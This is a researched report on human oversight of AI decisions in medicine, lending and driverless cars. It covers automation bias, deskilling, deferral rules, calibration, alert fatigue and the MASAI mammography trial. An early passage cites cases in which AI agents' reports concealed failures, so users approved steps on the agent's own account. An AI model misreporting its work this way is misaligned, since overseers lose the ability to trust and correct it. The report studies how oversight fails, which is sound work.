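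Whichever source they used, the students were less likely to adjust a badly wrong estimate than a slightly wrong one, and when they did adjust a bad one, they tended to move it less. This was their most worrying habit, because reviewers are supposed to be most useful against large errors. But a short profile gives little sign of which estimates are far off, so the habit seems to reflect a lack of evidence more than too much trust.

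### Checking the machine against its own information

Suppose a model reaches 100 wrong conclusions from patient records, 60 of them because someone mistyped a blood test result as another plausible number. A reviewer who sees only the same records can't catch those 60, however alert, skilled and independent-minded they are, so the detection rate can't exceed 40 percent. A second reviewer with the same records would miss the same 60. Someone who could repeat the blood tests might be able to catch all 100.

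A similar pattern appears when doctors and a language model both work from written reports. In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, physicians sorted fatty deposits in the neck arteries into standard types. Help from the model DeepSeek-R1 cut the junior physicians' most common mistake from 88 readings to 21. In 33 of their 800 readings, however, they were right without the model and wrong with it. These cases typically involved ambiguous wording in the report, overlapping features or an unclear boundary between types. The model clearly helped overall, but when the report was unclear, the physicians couldn't determine whether to believe the model by rereading it.

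*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research in which users deferred more to answers that were harder to verify independently. This is a safety problem because people are then least likely to challenge the outputs that are hardest to check.

AI agents make the problem worse because much of what their users see is the agent's own account of its work. Mitchell and colleagues describe experienced software developers who treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. They also cite cases in which agents' reports concealed failures. A user who approves a step based on such a report is relying on the agent's own account to check its work. The doctors who reviewed g-AMIE's notes did better at correcting misstated details, and they could check the notes against the patient's side of the transcript, which the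 system hadn't written.

### Attention when errors are rare

If a system is wrong once in a hundred cases, a reviewer who approves every output without reading it is right the other 99 times, so careful checking almost always feels like wasted effort. Users of AI agents who approve one prompt after another develop what Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue and stop paying close attention. Drivers who supervise a car that mostly steers itself also struggle to stay attentive.

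Laboratory studies of doctors barely test this problem, because doing so would take too many cases. The planted errors affected 30 percent of the later mammograms and half of the recommendations in the faulty-advice arm of the 2025 trial. With a system that is wrong 1 percent of the time, a radiologist would have to read about 1,200 mammograms to encounter 12 errors. Participants also know they are being studied. The detection rates from these experiments therefore mostly reflect attentive reviewers, and reviewers could easily do worse in routine work.

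*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites two smaller experiments on attention. In one, doctors moved their eyes less during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel, when an AI was marking possible growths on the screen. In the other, doctors reading mammograms detected less on their own when they expected computer support. Neither effect depends on the machine giving a wrong answer. The doctors searched less because they thought the computer was searching too, which makes them more likely to miss whatever it overlooks.

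### Skill that fades with disuse

Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic argument about skill in 1983 and called it an irony of automation. Designers automate a task and leave the operator to step in when the automation fails, but the operator stayed skilled by doing the task. The more the machine can do, the less the operator practises and the less they know about the current state of the process, so they are worst prepared when they have to take over. Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to people who learn a job with an AI agent from the start and may never acquire the skill. An organisation whose senior staff trained before the system arrived might not notice for years.

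The colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues is the most prominent evidence for this in medicine. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI that highlights possible growths, as part of a trial that switched it on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The adenoma detection rate, which is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer), fell from 28.4 percent of 795 examinations to 22.4 percent of 648. This is a drop of 6 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

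Doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI, so something else that changed that winter, most obviously workload, could explain the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, noted in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI, and that busier doctors may be more tired or have less time. Budzyń and colleagues list the same weakness. Poland had suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, which allowed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The researchers had no record of how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel, which might have shown whether they were rushing.

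The patients also changed, but not in a way that obviously explains the result. The later group was slightly younger but included more men, who have more adenomas. The association with AI remained after adjusting for age and sex. The drop was largest in the two centres that started with the highest rates, as would be expected from regression towards the mean. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change.

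Detection was also lower than before in the examinations that used AI, at 25.3 percent. A heavier workload could have reduced detection in all examinations, with or without AI, and the AI could have recovered some of the loss. Equally, the doctors could have grown dependent on the AI, which only partly made up for their lower detection. These data can't distinguish the two explanations.

A Norwegian study with a different design found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3 percent before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent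 afterwards. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 percent to 39.5 percent with AI and fell to 36.3 percent without it, but the before and after figures were practically the same once the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients.

This study is also limited because three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and because trainees normally improve over two years, which could hide some loss of skill. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, cites a longer, three-year study by Okumura and colleagues as reassuring, but Pedersen and colleagues raise the same objection to it.

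Pedersen and colleagues, including Yuichi Mori, who also co-authored the Polish study, suggest that the two results are compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when they were measured, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, and the effect may fade once the AI is gone. If that is right, the Polish study is weak evidence for Bainbridge's argument. Doctors with 27 years of experience are unlikely to forget how to find a polyp in three months, and much more likely to stop searching as hard. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused. The drop would then be a problem of attention, which should be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. Slow erosion of skill over a career remains plausible, but neither study lasted long enough to test it in experienced doctors.

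### When the pair does better than either alone

Besides missing errors, reviewers turn some correct outputs into wrong ones. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled experiments that measured the net effect of both. A search for studies published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together found 106 experiments with 370 results. To combine results from different tasks, the paper used Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

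| Combination compared with | Tasks | Average *g* |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | All | +0.64 |
| The better of the two alone | All | −0.23 |
| The better of the two alone | Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| The better of the two alone | Creating text, images or other content | +0.19 |
| The better of the two alone | Those where people beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The better of the two alone | Those where the AI beat people | −0.54 |

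An AI usually helps the person, but the pair usually does worse than the better of the two alone. The figure for creating content rests on only 34 results and could be zero. Most approval work means choosing between fixed options, and a person made the final decision in more than 95 percent of the systems, so the unfavourable rows are the relevant ones here.

The last two rows show when a human decision-maker adds something. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate them with work by Cabrera and colleagues, which used the same screen and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. In sorting pictures of birds, the AI scored 73 percent, people 81 percent and the two together 90 percent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI also scored 73 percent, but people scored only 55 percent and the two together 69 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues think people can tell when to trust the machine only if they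 are good at the task themselves. This hypothesis fits the arithmetic of *d* and *f*.

It also means that the favourable cases become rarer as AI improves. A later review of 52 clinical studies, which Medical Economics cites, found that teams of doctors and AI did not outperform the AI alone. The same article mentions that people also tend to override algorithms even after learning that the algorithms are more accurate. This tendency, the opposite of automation bias, is strongest among highly trained experts.

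Averages do leave out the protection a reviewer gives when the AI breaks down. The heart-sound participants lowered accuracy by about nine points while the AI was working and raised it by 58 points when the AI was wrong every time. If all mistakes are equally harmful, reviewers like these do more good than harm only when the AI is completely broken more than about an eighth of the time, and no hospital would keep such a system. An automatic check on the AI's performance would protect against breakdowns with a much smaller loss of accuracy, and Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy doctors to run one.

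### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

The most popular remedy for automation bias is to make reviewers commit to their own answer first. In the heart-sound trial, participants who decided first did no better across all four blocks than those who saw the AI's recommendation from the start. In the last block they did worse, getting 52 percent right against 65 percent. Hiding a model's recommendation until reviewers have decided may therefore not protect a lender as well as expected.

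The reason seems to be that participants who decided first took each disagreement with the AI as a sign that their own judgment was getting worse. They rated themselves less confident in their initial answers as the trial went on, although the answers were no less accurate, and this confidence fell before their trust in the AI did.

Given what the participants had been told, that was reasonable. If a doctor is right 80 percent of the time, an AI is right 96 percent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, the AI will be right in about six of every seven disagreements. A doctor who believes this should usually defer to the AI. The participants' mistake was to keep believing an accuracy figure that was no longer true, and deciding first does not correct that figure.

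Deciding first could still help the organisation if it keeps the first answers. The same doctor would disagree with a 90 percent accurate AI on about 26 percent of cases, with a 50 percent accurate AI on 50 percent, and with an AI that is always wrong on 80 percent. A hospital that logged disagreements across its staff would quickly see such a jump, even if most individual doctors had noticed nothing. A random sample of cases would be enough, as it would for the lender.

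This is one trial of one narrow task, and the result might differ for images or for doctors who can order another test when they disagree with the machine.

### Confidence displays and explanations

Reviewers who misjudge how reliable a machine is may make better decisions if they have more information about its reliability, but this depends on the kind of information. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect from displaying the AI's confidence. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) reports an experiment with 272 participants that tested five ways of telling people how well an AI performs. Stating the AI's overall accuracy, which is the usual practice, did not improve participants' decisions, but showing how it had performed on similar earlier cases did. That information was especially useful when the AI was confident but wrong.

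*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 72 physicians received six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating shown with a red, amber or green light. The rating averaged the judgements of three language models from different families. The physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

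The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it can't show which one worked. Wang's results suggest that it was the light. A light shows a doctor where to focus and adds judgements from outside the model under review, so it helps with both attention and evidence. But the trial may overstate the light's benefit because researchers planted the errors. Other models will readily detect a mistake inserted into an otherwise competent answer. When a misleading case causes a model to make its own mistake, models trained on similar text may make the same one and show a green light. A trial that used the model's natural errors would be a harder test.

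Explanations have a poorer record. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect from them either. An AI system can produce a fluent justification for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that an explanation can sometimes increase trust in a wrong recommendation.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think the design of the experiments was at fault. They reexamined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that the typical experiment gave people about 30 cases, no practice and no indication of whether they had been right. Only 10 papers included outcome feedback, which told participants the correct answer after each case. When people had explanations but no feedback, the human–AI combination did worse than the better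 of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). When they had both explanations and feedback, the combination did better (*g* = +0.30).

Feedback could plausibly help, because people can't learn when to distrust an explanation without finding out when it was wrong. But the positive figure comes from only 24 results, and its interval includes zero. No experiment in the collection randomly varied whether people got feedback, so the studies that offered it may have differed from the rest in other ways. Berger and colleagues acknowledge this and call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

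Feedback is also hard to arrange outside a laboratory. A radiologist may wait months to learn whether a patient had cancer, and a lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Berger and colleagues note that people learn poorly from delayed or noisy feedback. Planting test errors in the queue is one way to give reviewers quick feedback.

### Training and practice

All of the physicians in the 2025 ChatGPT trial had completed a 20-hour course on how language models work, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They still did markedly worse when given faulty advice, so the training didn't fully protect them. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course reduced the effect.

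Knowledge of the task may protect people more than knowledge of AI. The most experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment caught more than twice as many wrong suggestions as the least experienced. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with written breast-imaging cases, reports that more advanced radiology training was strongly protective, but only 20 residents took part. Experience made no difference in the heart-sound trial. Participants there rated their own skill at listening to hearts as middling, and years of general medical practice may do little to improve it.

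Regular practice without the system is the usual answer to Bainbridge, but it has less evidence behind it than its popularity suggests. The Polish doctors were already getting such practice. In the later period, they did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI, on days when the centre had switched it off, and the drop in detection appeared in those procedures. If AI caused the drop, alternating between assisted and unassisted work did not prevent it. The Norwegian doctors kept their detection rates after months with the AI on, which suggests that they hadn't needed much practice without it. Neither study compared doctors who had regular AI-free days with colleagues who had none, so nobody yet knows how many such days a hospital should schedule.

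## Choosing which cases go to a person

Reviewers who check everything spend most of their time on answers that were already right. An organisation can instead let the system decide the cases it will probably get right and send the others to a person. This arrangement, called deferral, keeps a human in the loop for some cases, while the system's decisions on the rest take effect without review. Driverless cars that request help from a remote worker in unfamiliar situations use a similar approach.

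### Weighing an error against a review

Deferral takes three steps. The model scores a case, software converts the score into a probability *p* that the model's answer is right, and a rule uses *p* to determine whether to accept that answer or send the case to a person.

The rule derives from Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which worked out when a pattern-recognition machine should decline to answer. Chow assigned a fixed penalty to declining. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.2 for declining. The machine therefore answers yes if the probability of yes is above 80 percent, no if it is below 20 percent, and declines in between.

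If the declined case goes to a person, that person takes time and also makes mistakes. Let *L* be the loss from an error, *c* the cost of a review and *h* the person's error rate. Deciding automatically has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*L*, and deferring has an expected cost of *c* + *hL*. The system should therefore defer when

(1 − *p*)*L* > *c* + *hL*

Suppose a wrong loan decision costs a lender $10,000, a review by an underwriter costs $20, and underwriters are wrong 3 percent of the time. Sending an application to an underwriter then has an expected cost of $320, which is $20 for the review plus $300 for human error. The lender should therefore send an application to an underwriter when the model's chance of error exceeds 3.2 percent.

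Almost all of that threshold comes from the underwriters' mistakes. Dividing both sides by *L* gives 1 − *p* > *c*/*L* + *h*, so higher stakes shrink only *c*/*L*. If a wrong decision cost $1 million, the threshold would still be just above 3 percent. High stakes can justify an expensive review, but only if the reviewer is less likely than the machine to get the case wrong.

This version assumes that all errors are equally bad. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) sets out the general form, in which the system calculates the expected loss of each possible answer and compares the lowest with the loss from declining to answer. Suppose a scan has a 2 percent chance of showing cancer, and a missed cancer counts as a loss of 100 units, against 1 for a needless follow-up. Calling the scan healthy is 98 percent likely to be right, but its expected loss is 2 units, compared with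 0.98 for a follow-up. A system based only on confidence would choose the worse answer without referring the scan to a person.

### Calibration

All of this depends on *p* being calibrated, which means that when the model assigns a probability of 97 percent, it is right 97 percent of the time. To check, developers take cases with known outcomes that they didn't use for training, group them by score and count how often the model was right in each group. They can then replace each score with the observed frequency for its group.

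Suppose the lender's model is right in only 93 percent of the cases to which it assigns 97 percent confidence. The stated chance of error is 3 percent, just under the threshold, so the lender decides these cases automatically. Every 1,000 of them contain 70 errors, which cost $700,000. Sending all 1,000 cases to the underwriters would have cost $320,000.

Many scores look like percentages but aren't. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic patient records, sells a model that scores hospital patients from 0 to 100 for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested a version trained on their own hospitals' records and warned that a score of 60 did not mean a 60 percent risk. If read as percentages, the scores were off by about 5 percentage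 points on average, and only 2.9 percent of visits to these hospitals involved sepsis.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities are wrong. The paper proposed a separate threshold for each type of answer, which would help a lender whose model was overconfident about refusals but not about approvals. Chow's rule does tolerate some inaccuracy, because a probability only has to put the case on the correct side of the threshold. Labelling a case 99.9 percent when it is really 99 percent doesn't change the lender's decision if both figures are above the threshold.

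An organisation with a fixed number of reviewers can avoid most of the problem by sending them the cases the model is least certain about until their time runs out. This only requires the model to rank cases correctly. But staffing then determines how much risk goes unreviewed, and the review workload stays the same even in months when the model performs badly.

### Learning where people do better

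The human error rate *h* is at least as hard to estimate, because cases that are hard for a model are often hard for people too. Suppose the underwriters are wrong on 3 percent of ordinary applications but 12 percent of those that are hard for the model. If *h* is set at 3 percent and the model has a 5 percent chance of error on each of 1,000 hard applications, the rule sends them all to the underwriters, who make 120 mistakes where the model would have made 50.

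In the field called learning to defer, researchers try to estimate human performance case by case. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) traces the field from Chow to work in 2018 that first included the human expert's decision in the loss function. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) shows that when reviews are free and all errors count equally, the ideal rule is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right about that case. The expert may have information the model lacks, such as what a patient said in the consulting room, so the system has to learn when that information tends to matter without having access to it.

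The obvious method is to train the model, train a second one to predict when the expert will be right, and compare the two. Mozannar and Sontag object that this trains the first model on every case, including those it will never decide. They give an example with two groups of cases and a model that can only draw a straight line between the possible answers. The expert is perfect on the larger group. A straight line works well for the smaller group but not for both together, so a model trained on all the cases does badly on both groups. It would be better to fit the model to the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert.

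One method trains a single model both to answer cases and to choose which ones go to an expert. The model gets one extra possible output, "defer", alongside its ordinary answers. Developers train it on past cases for which they have both the correct answer and the expert's answer, and reward the "defer" output on cases the expert got right. With enough data and a flexible enough model, this method learns the ideal rule for when to defer.

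Later papers drop some of the simplifying assumptions. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) covers the choice between several experts. It also points out that earlier training methods aren't guaranteed to find a perfect division of labour, even when the model is capable of one. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and Nguyen, 2026) doesn't assume that people perform equally well all day. Its system tracks how much work the expert has done and uses fatigue curves based on psychological research to decide whether to send more. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) treats experts as a queue, so the cost of deferring a case depends on how many are already waiting. If delays from a backlog added $200 to the cost of each of the lender's reviews, the threshold would rise from 3.2 to 5.2 percent.

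This research is weakest in how it represents experts. Mozannar and Sontag tested their method on image collections, offensive posts and chest X-rays, and they simulated the experts who read the X-rays. A simulated expert has fixed strengths that an algorithm can learn, but a hospital's staff change from shift to shift, and few hospitals have thousands of recorded answers from each doctor on cases with a known outcome.

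### The Swedish mammography trial

The best real-world test, the MASAI trial in Sweden, used a much simpler rule. Sweden normally has two radiologists read every screening mammogram, but in the trial an AI system's scores determined which scans got a second reader. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* that the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to AI-supported screening or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022.

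The AI, called Transpara, scored each scan from 1 to 10, on a scale designed to place about a tenth of scans at each score. One radiologist read each scan scoring 1 to 9, and two read each scan scoring 10. In practice, 7.2 percent scored 10. The riskiest scans, about 1 percent, carried an extra flag, and radiologists were instructed to recall those women for more tests unless the finding was obviously false. On scans scoring 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists were supposed to display only after reading the scan themselves. Scans that the software failed to process received the standard reading.

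Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They include the cancers that screening missed. The table's interval cancer counts are from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

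| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings and found 29 percent more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. The rate of interval cancers was 12 percent lower, but the confidence interval runs from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20 percent, and it narrowly did. Lund University's headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases", is slightly stronger than the result supports, since a difference of 11 cancers could easily be chance.

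AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years, so most of the extra cancers would not have surfaced in that time. Some would have been found at the next screening, when they might have been harder to treat, and some might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues point out that most were small invasive tumours and that the least aggressive kind of pre-invasive growth did not increase, which favours the first explanation. Only results from later screening rounds can show which explanation is right.

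The trial also used the scores to reduce the number of second readings while giving radiologists the scores and marks to help them find cancers, and the reported results can't separate the effects of these two changes. The workload saving clearly came from having fewer second readings. The additional cancers were probably found because of the scores and marks, since removing a second reader shouldn't reveal more tumours.

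The radiologists often overruled the AI. They recalled only 38.9 percent of the women whose scans carried the extra flag, despite being told to recall unless the finding was obviously false. Hernström and colleagues credit this readiness to dismiss flags with keeping false alarms low. The result is encouraging after the automation bias described in the previous section, although these radiologists were mostly experienced and worked in a programme that recalls few women.

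At least one person read every scan in MASAI, so the trial supports using AI to decide which scans get a second reading but provides little evidence about letting it clear scans alone. A different Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to testing that. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI alone detected 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists in that trial, with a confidence interval of 0.93 to 1.04. True deferral would fall between those two designs, with AI clearing the lowest-risk scans and people reading the rest. National programmes have reported gains like MASAI's from other ways of using AI. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* gives detection rates of 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it among 463,094 German women, although the German study did not assign women at random.

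### Alerts and the base rate

In deferral, the machine does the work and passes on the cases it can't handle, whereas an alert interrupts people who are doing other work. Both methods send selected cases to a person and assume that the remaining cases need no human attention.

Alerts usually concern rare events, so many of them are false, as in the earlier example of a bank's fraud screen. Suppose 1 percent of 10,000 patients have a condition, and an alert goes off for 80 percent of them (its sensitivity) and does not go off for 95 percent of the others (its specificity). It goes off for 80 of the 100 patients with the condition and for 495 of the 9,900 without it, so about one in seven of the 575 alerts is real.

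In general, the share of alerts that are real is

(prevalence × sensitivity) / (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity))

Detecting more of the sick patients barely changes the share of alerts that are real. Even with perfect sensitivity, it would be one in six. Raising specificity from 95 to 99.2 percent instead would make it one in two.

### Sepsis alerts

The first version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2018, reached hundreds of American hospitals before outside researchers tested it at the University of Michigan. *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, summarises their 2021 findings. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of 38,455 hospital stays. The model missed 67 percent of those cases, although it raised alerts for 18 percent of all patients. According to Patient Safety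 Solutions, 12 percent of the alerts were correct.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it at four health systems. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested it at three Boston-area hospitals run by Tufts Medicine. The table also includes Dutta and colleagues' results from Mass General Brigham, another Boston system. Each hospital visit is counted once, however many alerts it produced.

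| Model and place | Visits with sepsis | Sepsis cases caught | Flagged visits with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, Michigan | 7% | 33% | 12% |
| Version 2, four health systems | 1.8–6.4% | 60% | 13–26% |
| Version 2, Tufts | 3.3% | 62% | 14.5% |
| Version 2, Mass General Brigham | 2.9% | 82% | 11.4% |

The second version is clearly better. When Wong and colleagues set both versions to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases at the same hospitals, only 7 to 14 percent of the visits flagged by the first version involved sepsis. But the second version still produces many false alerts because few visits involve sepsis. At Tufts, it correctly flagged 650 of the 1,049 visits with sepsis. Its specificity was 87.6 percent, so it also flagged about 3,800 of the 30,902 visits without sepsis.

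The model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, so one patient can set off many alerts, and nurses and doctors see each one separately. Tuttle and colleagues found six false alerts for every true one when they counted each stay once, but 24 when they assessed predictions throughout each stay. If each check takes ten minutes, staff spend about 70 minutes per true alert by the first count and more than four hours by the second.

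Hospitals often mute a patient's alerts for several hours after the first one. Wong and colleagues found that an eight-hour mute would greatly reduce the number of alerts without making them more accurate. At Tufts, it would have made the model hardly better than chance at telling who was about to develop sepsis. Tuttle and colleagues suggest that patients who later develop sepsis often set off an early false alert, which mutes the later alert for actual sepsis.

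A system with a high share of false alerts can still be useful. Version 2 typically flagged true cases 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first ordered tests or antibiotics, depending on the health system, and earlier treatment saves lives. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found that the risk of death was 19 percent lower where emergency departments used sepsis alerts. Those studies covered many different systems, and an association can't show how much of the difference the alerts caused. None of the three evaluations of version 2 measured whether patients did better.

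Staff who have seen many false alerts can start dismissing all of them, a problem called alert fatigue. Control rooms have the same problem when hundreds of alarms go off together. Each extra alert takes time and also makes people less likely to respond to the next one. The cost rule leaves out this drop in responsiveness unless someone adds it to *c*.

### Fraud and money-laundering alerts

Banks often look for something rarer than sepsis. If a bank monitors a million customers and one in 1,000 is laundering money, an alert as accurate as the one in the worked example would produce 800 true alerts and 49,950 false ones each month, so about one in 63 would be real. Reviewing them at 20 minutes each would keep about 106 analysts busy full time. To get back to one real alert in seven, the bank would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 5 percent to about 0.5 percent.

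Under the cost rule, checking payments for fraud can be worthwhile even when most alarms are false. The fraud screen described earlier raised 22 alarms for each real fraud, so 21 of every 22 were false. If each check costs $5 and always catches the fraud, checking pays for itself on payments above about $110. A sensible bank would therefore use a lower threshold for large payments than for small ones. It should also count the annoyance to honest customers whose payments it holds up.

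Money laundering is harder to fit into the rule because the bank doesn't lose the laundered money. The bank mainly risks a fine, and other people bear the wider harm, so *L* depends on whose losses count.

Banks also get less feedback on laundering alerts than on fraud alerts. Fraud victims usually complain, so the bank finds out which payments were fraudulent and can calibrate its model. When an analyst reports suspected laundering to the authorities, the bank seldom hears whether a crime took place. The "false positive rate" for laundering alerts is therefore usually the share that analysts closed without filing a report, which makes it an override rate. If tired analysts start dismissing real cases, this rate goes up, and the bank may respond by raising the alert threshold. A model trained on the analysts' past decisions would learn to dismiss similar cases.

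### Errors that nobody sees

If a model defers only the cases it is unsure about, its confident errors never reach a person. Suppose the lender's model decides 9,000 applications itself and gets 1 percent wrong, and defers another 1,000 on which it would have been wrong 20 percent of the time. That makes 90 errors in the cases it keeps and 200 potential errors in those it defers. If the underwriters correct 60 percent of the errors they see, they fix 120 of the 290, or 41 percent. Flawless underwriters could fix only 69 percent.

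Normal operation won't reveal the 90 errors either. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* studies systems that receive human answers only for the cases they defer, and those answers contain no information about the cases a model was sure of. The lender can fix this by also sending reviewers a random sample of confident cases. In a sample of 500, it would expect about 5 errors if the model's error rate was 1 percent and about 16 if the rate had risen to the 3.2 percent threshold.

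MASAI had a stronger safeguard, because even the lowest-scoring scan went to a radiologist. The registry of later cancers showed what both the AI and the radiologists had missed. Few lenders have a similar record for the applicants they refuse.

### When conditions change

Calibration describes how a model performed on past cases and can become inaccurate when the cases change. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts from the first Epic model as COVID-19 arrived. Between the third week before each health system's first case and the third week after it, the number of patients fell by 35 percent while daily alerts rose by 43 percent. The share of patients setting off an alert rose from 9 to 21 percent. Nurses at the University of Michigan reported too many alerts, and the hospital paused them in April 2020.

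The researchers didn't measure accuracy, and some of those alerts may have been right, because hospitals had cancelled routine surgery and the patients who remained were sicker. But when the share of patients with alerts more than doubles, it is a problem for staff whether or not the alerts are correct. Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that Karandeep Singh, the study's senior researcher, said hospitals need a way to anticipate such surges. The number of alerts per patient is a warning sign that is easy to track, since hospitals can count alerts without knowing who turned out to have sepsis.

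Moving a model to another hospital can disrupt its performance as much as a pandemic can. In Wong and colleagues' study, one health system needed an alert threshold of 14 to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases with version 2 of the model, while another needed 37, even though each had tuned the model to its own patients. A hospital that copied its neighbour's threshold could miss far more cases than it expected, or send its wards far too many alerts.

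The alerts can also alter the data used to check them. The usual research definition of sepsis requires that a doctor has ordered antibiotics and a laboratory culture. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, so a doubtful case then counts as sepsis and the model looks more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk, though sepsis rates at their sites did not change noticeably after the new version was introduced.

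### Reviewers who see only hard cases

Deferral also changes the reviewers' work. An underwriter who once saw mostly routine applications now sees only doubtful ones, which is more tiring and leaves fewer ordinary files for comparison. After some months, a mildly unusual application may look normal because everything in the queue is odd, or an honest applicant may look suspicious because so many recent ones were dishonest.

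Radiologists adjust their judgments to how common they think cancer is. The designers of the MASAI trial tried to use this by showing them the AI's risk score, so that they would be slower to recall women with low-risk scans and quicker to recall those with high-risk ones. Hernström and colleagues call this a "beneficial bias". It is beneficial only if the scores are right, because when a scan that shows cancer gets a low score, only one radiologist reads it, and that radiologist expects to find nothing.

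The trial's radiologists kept reading scans at every level of risk, so it can't show what happens to people who see only difficult cases. The concern is plausible but largely untested. A lender could reduce it with little extra work, because the random sample of confident cases used to check the model also gives underwriters ordinary applications to review, provided that nobody labels them as easy.

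## Remote assistance for driverless vehicles

Driverless cars also refer difficult cases to people, but a car may be stopped in traffic while it waits for a response. In remote assistance, a worker in an office responds to a request from the car, which keeps control of its own driving. Unlike a safety driver inside the car, the worker usually does nothing until a request arrives.

Much of what companies have disclosed about remote assistance is in letters that seven of them, including the driverless-truck developer Aurora (2026), sent to US Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, gave the fullest account.

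### From question to answer

The driving software requests help when it encounters something ambiguous, such as an unusual road closure. Waymo's cars may also request help as an extra precaution, even when they could confidently continue. The request goes to an available agent who has passed a test for that type of question. Requests can range in difficulty from checking that the cabin is empty to suggesting a path around an obstacle.

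The agent then looks at live information from the car. At Zoox, another robotaxi company, agents can see what the car's sensors detect and the software's planned next action. The agent answers the question or proposes a path, then returns to a pool to await a request from any other car. Waymo told Markey that the average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds", including the agent's review of the scene.

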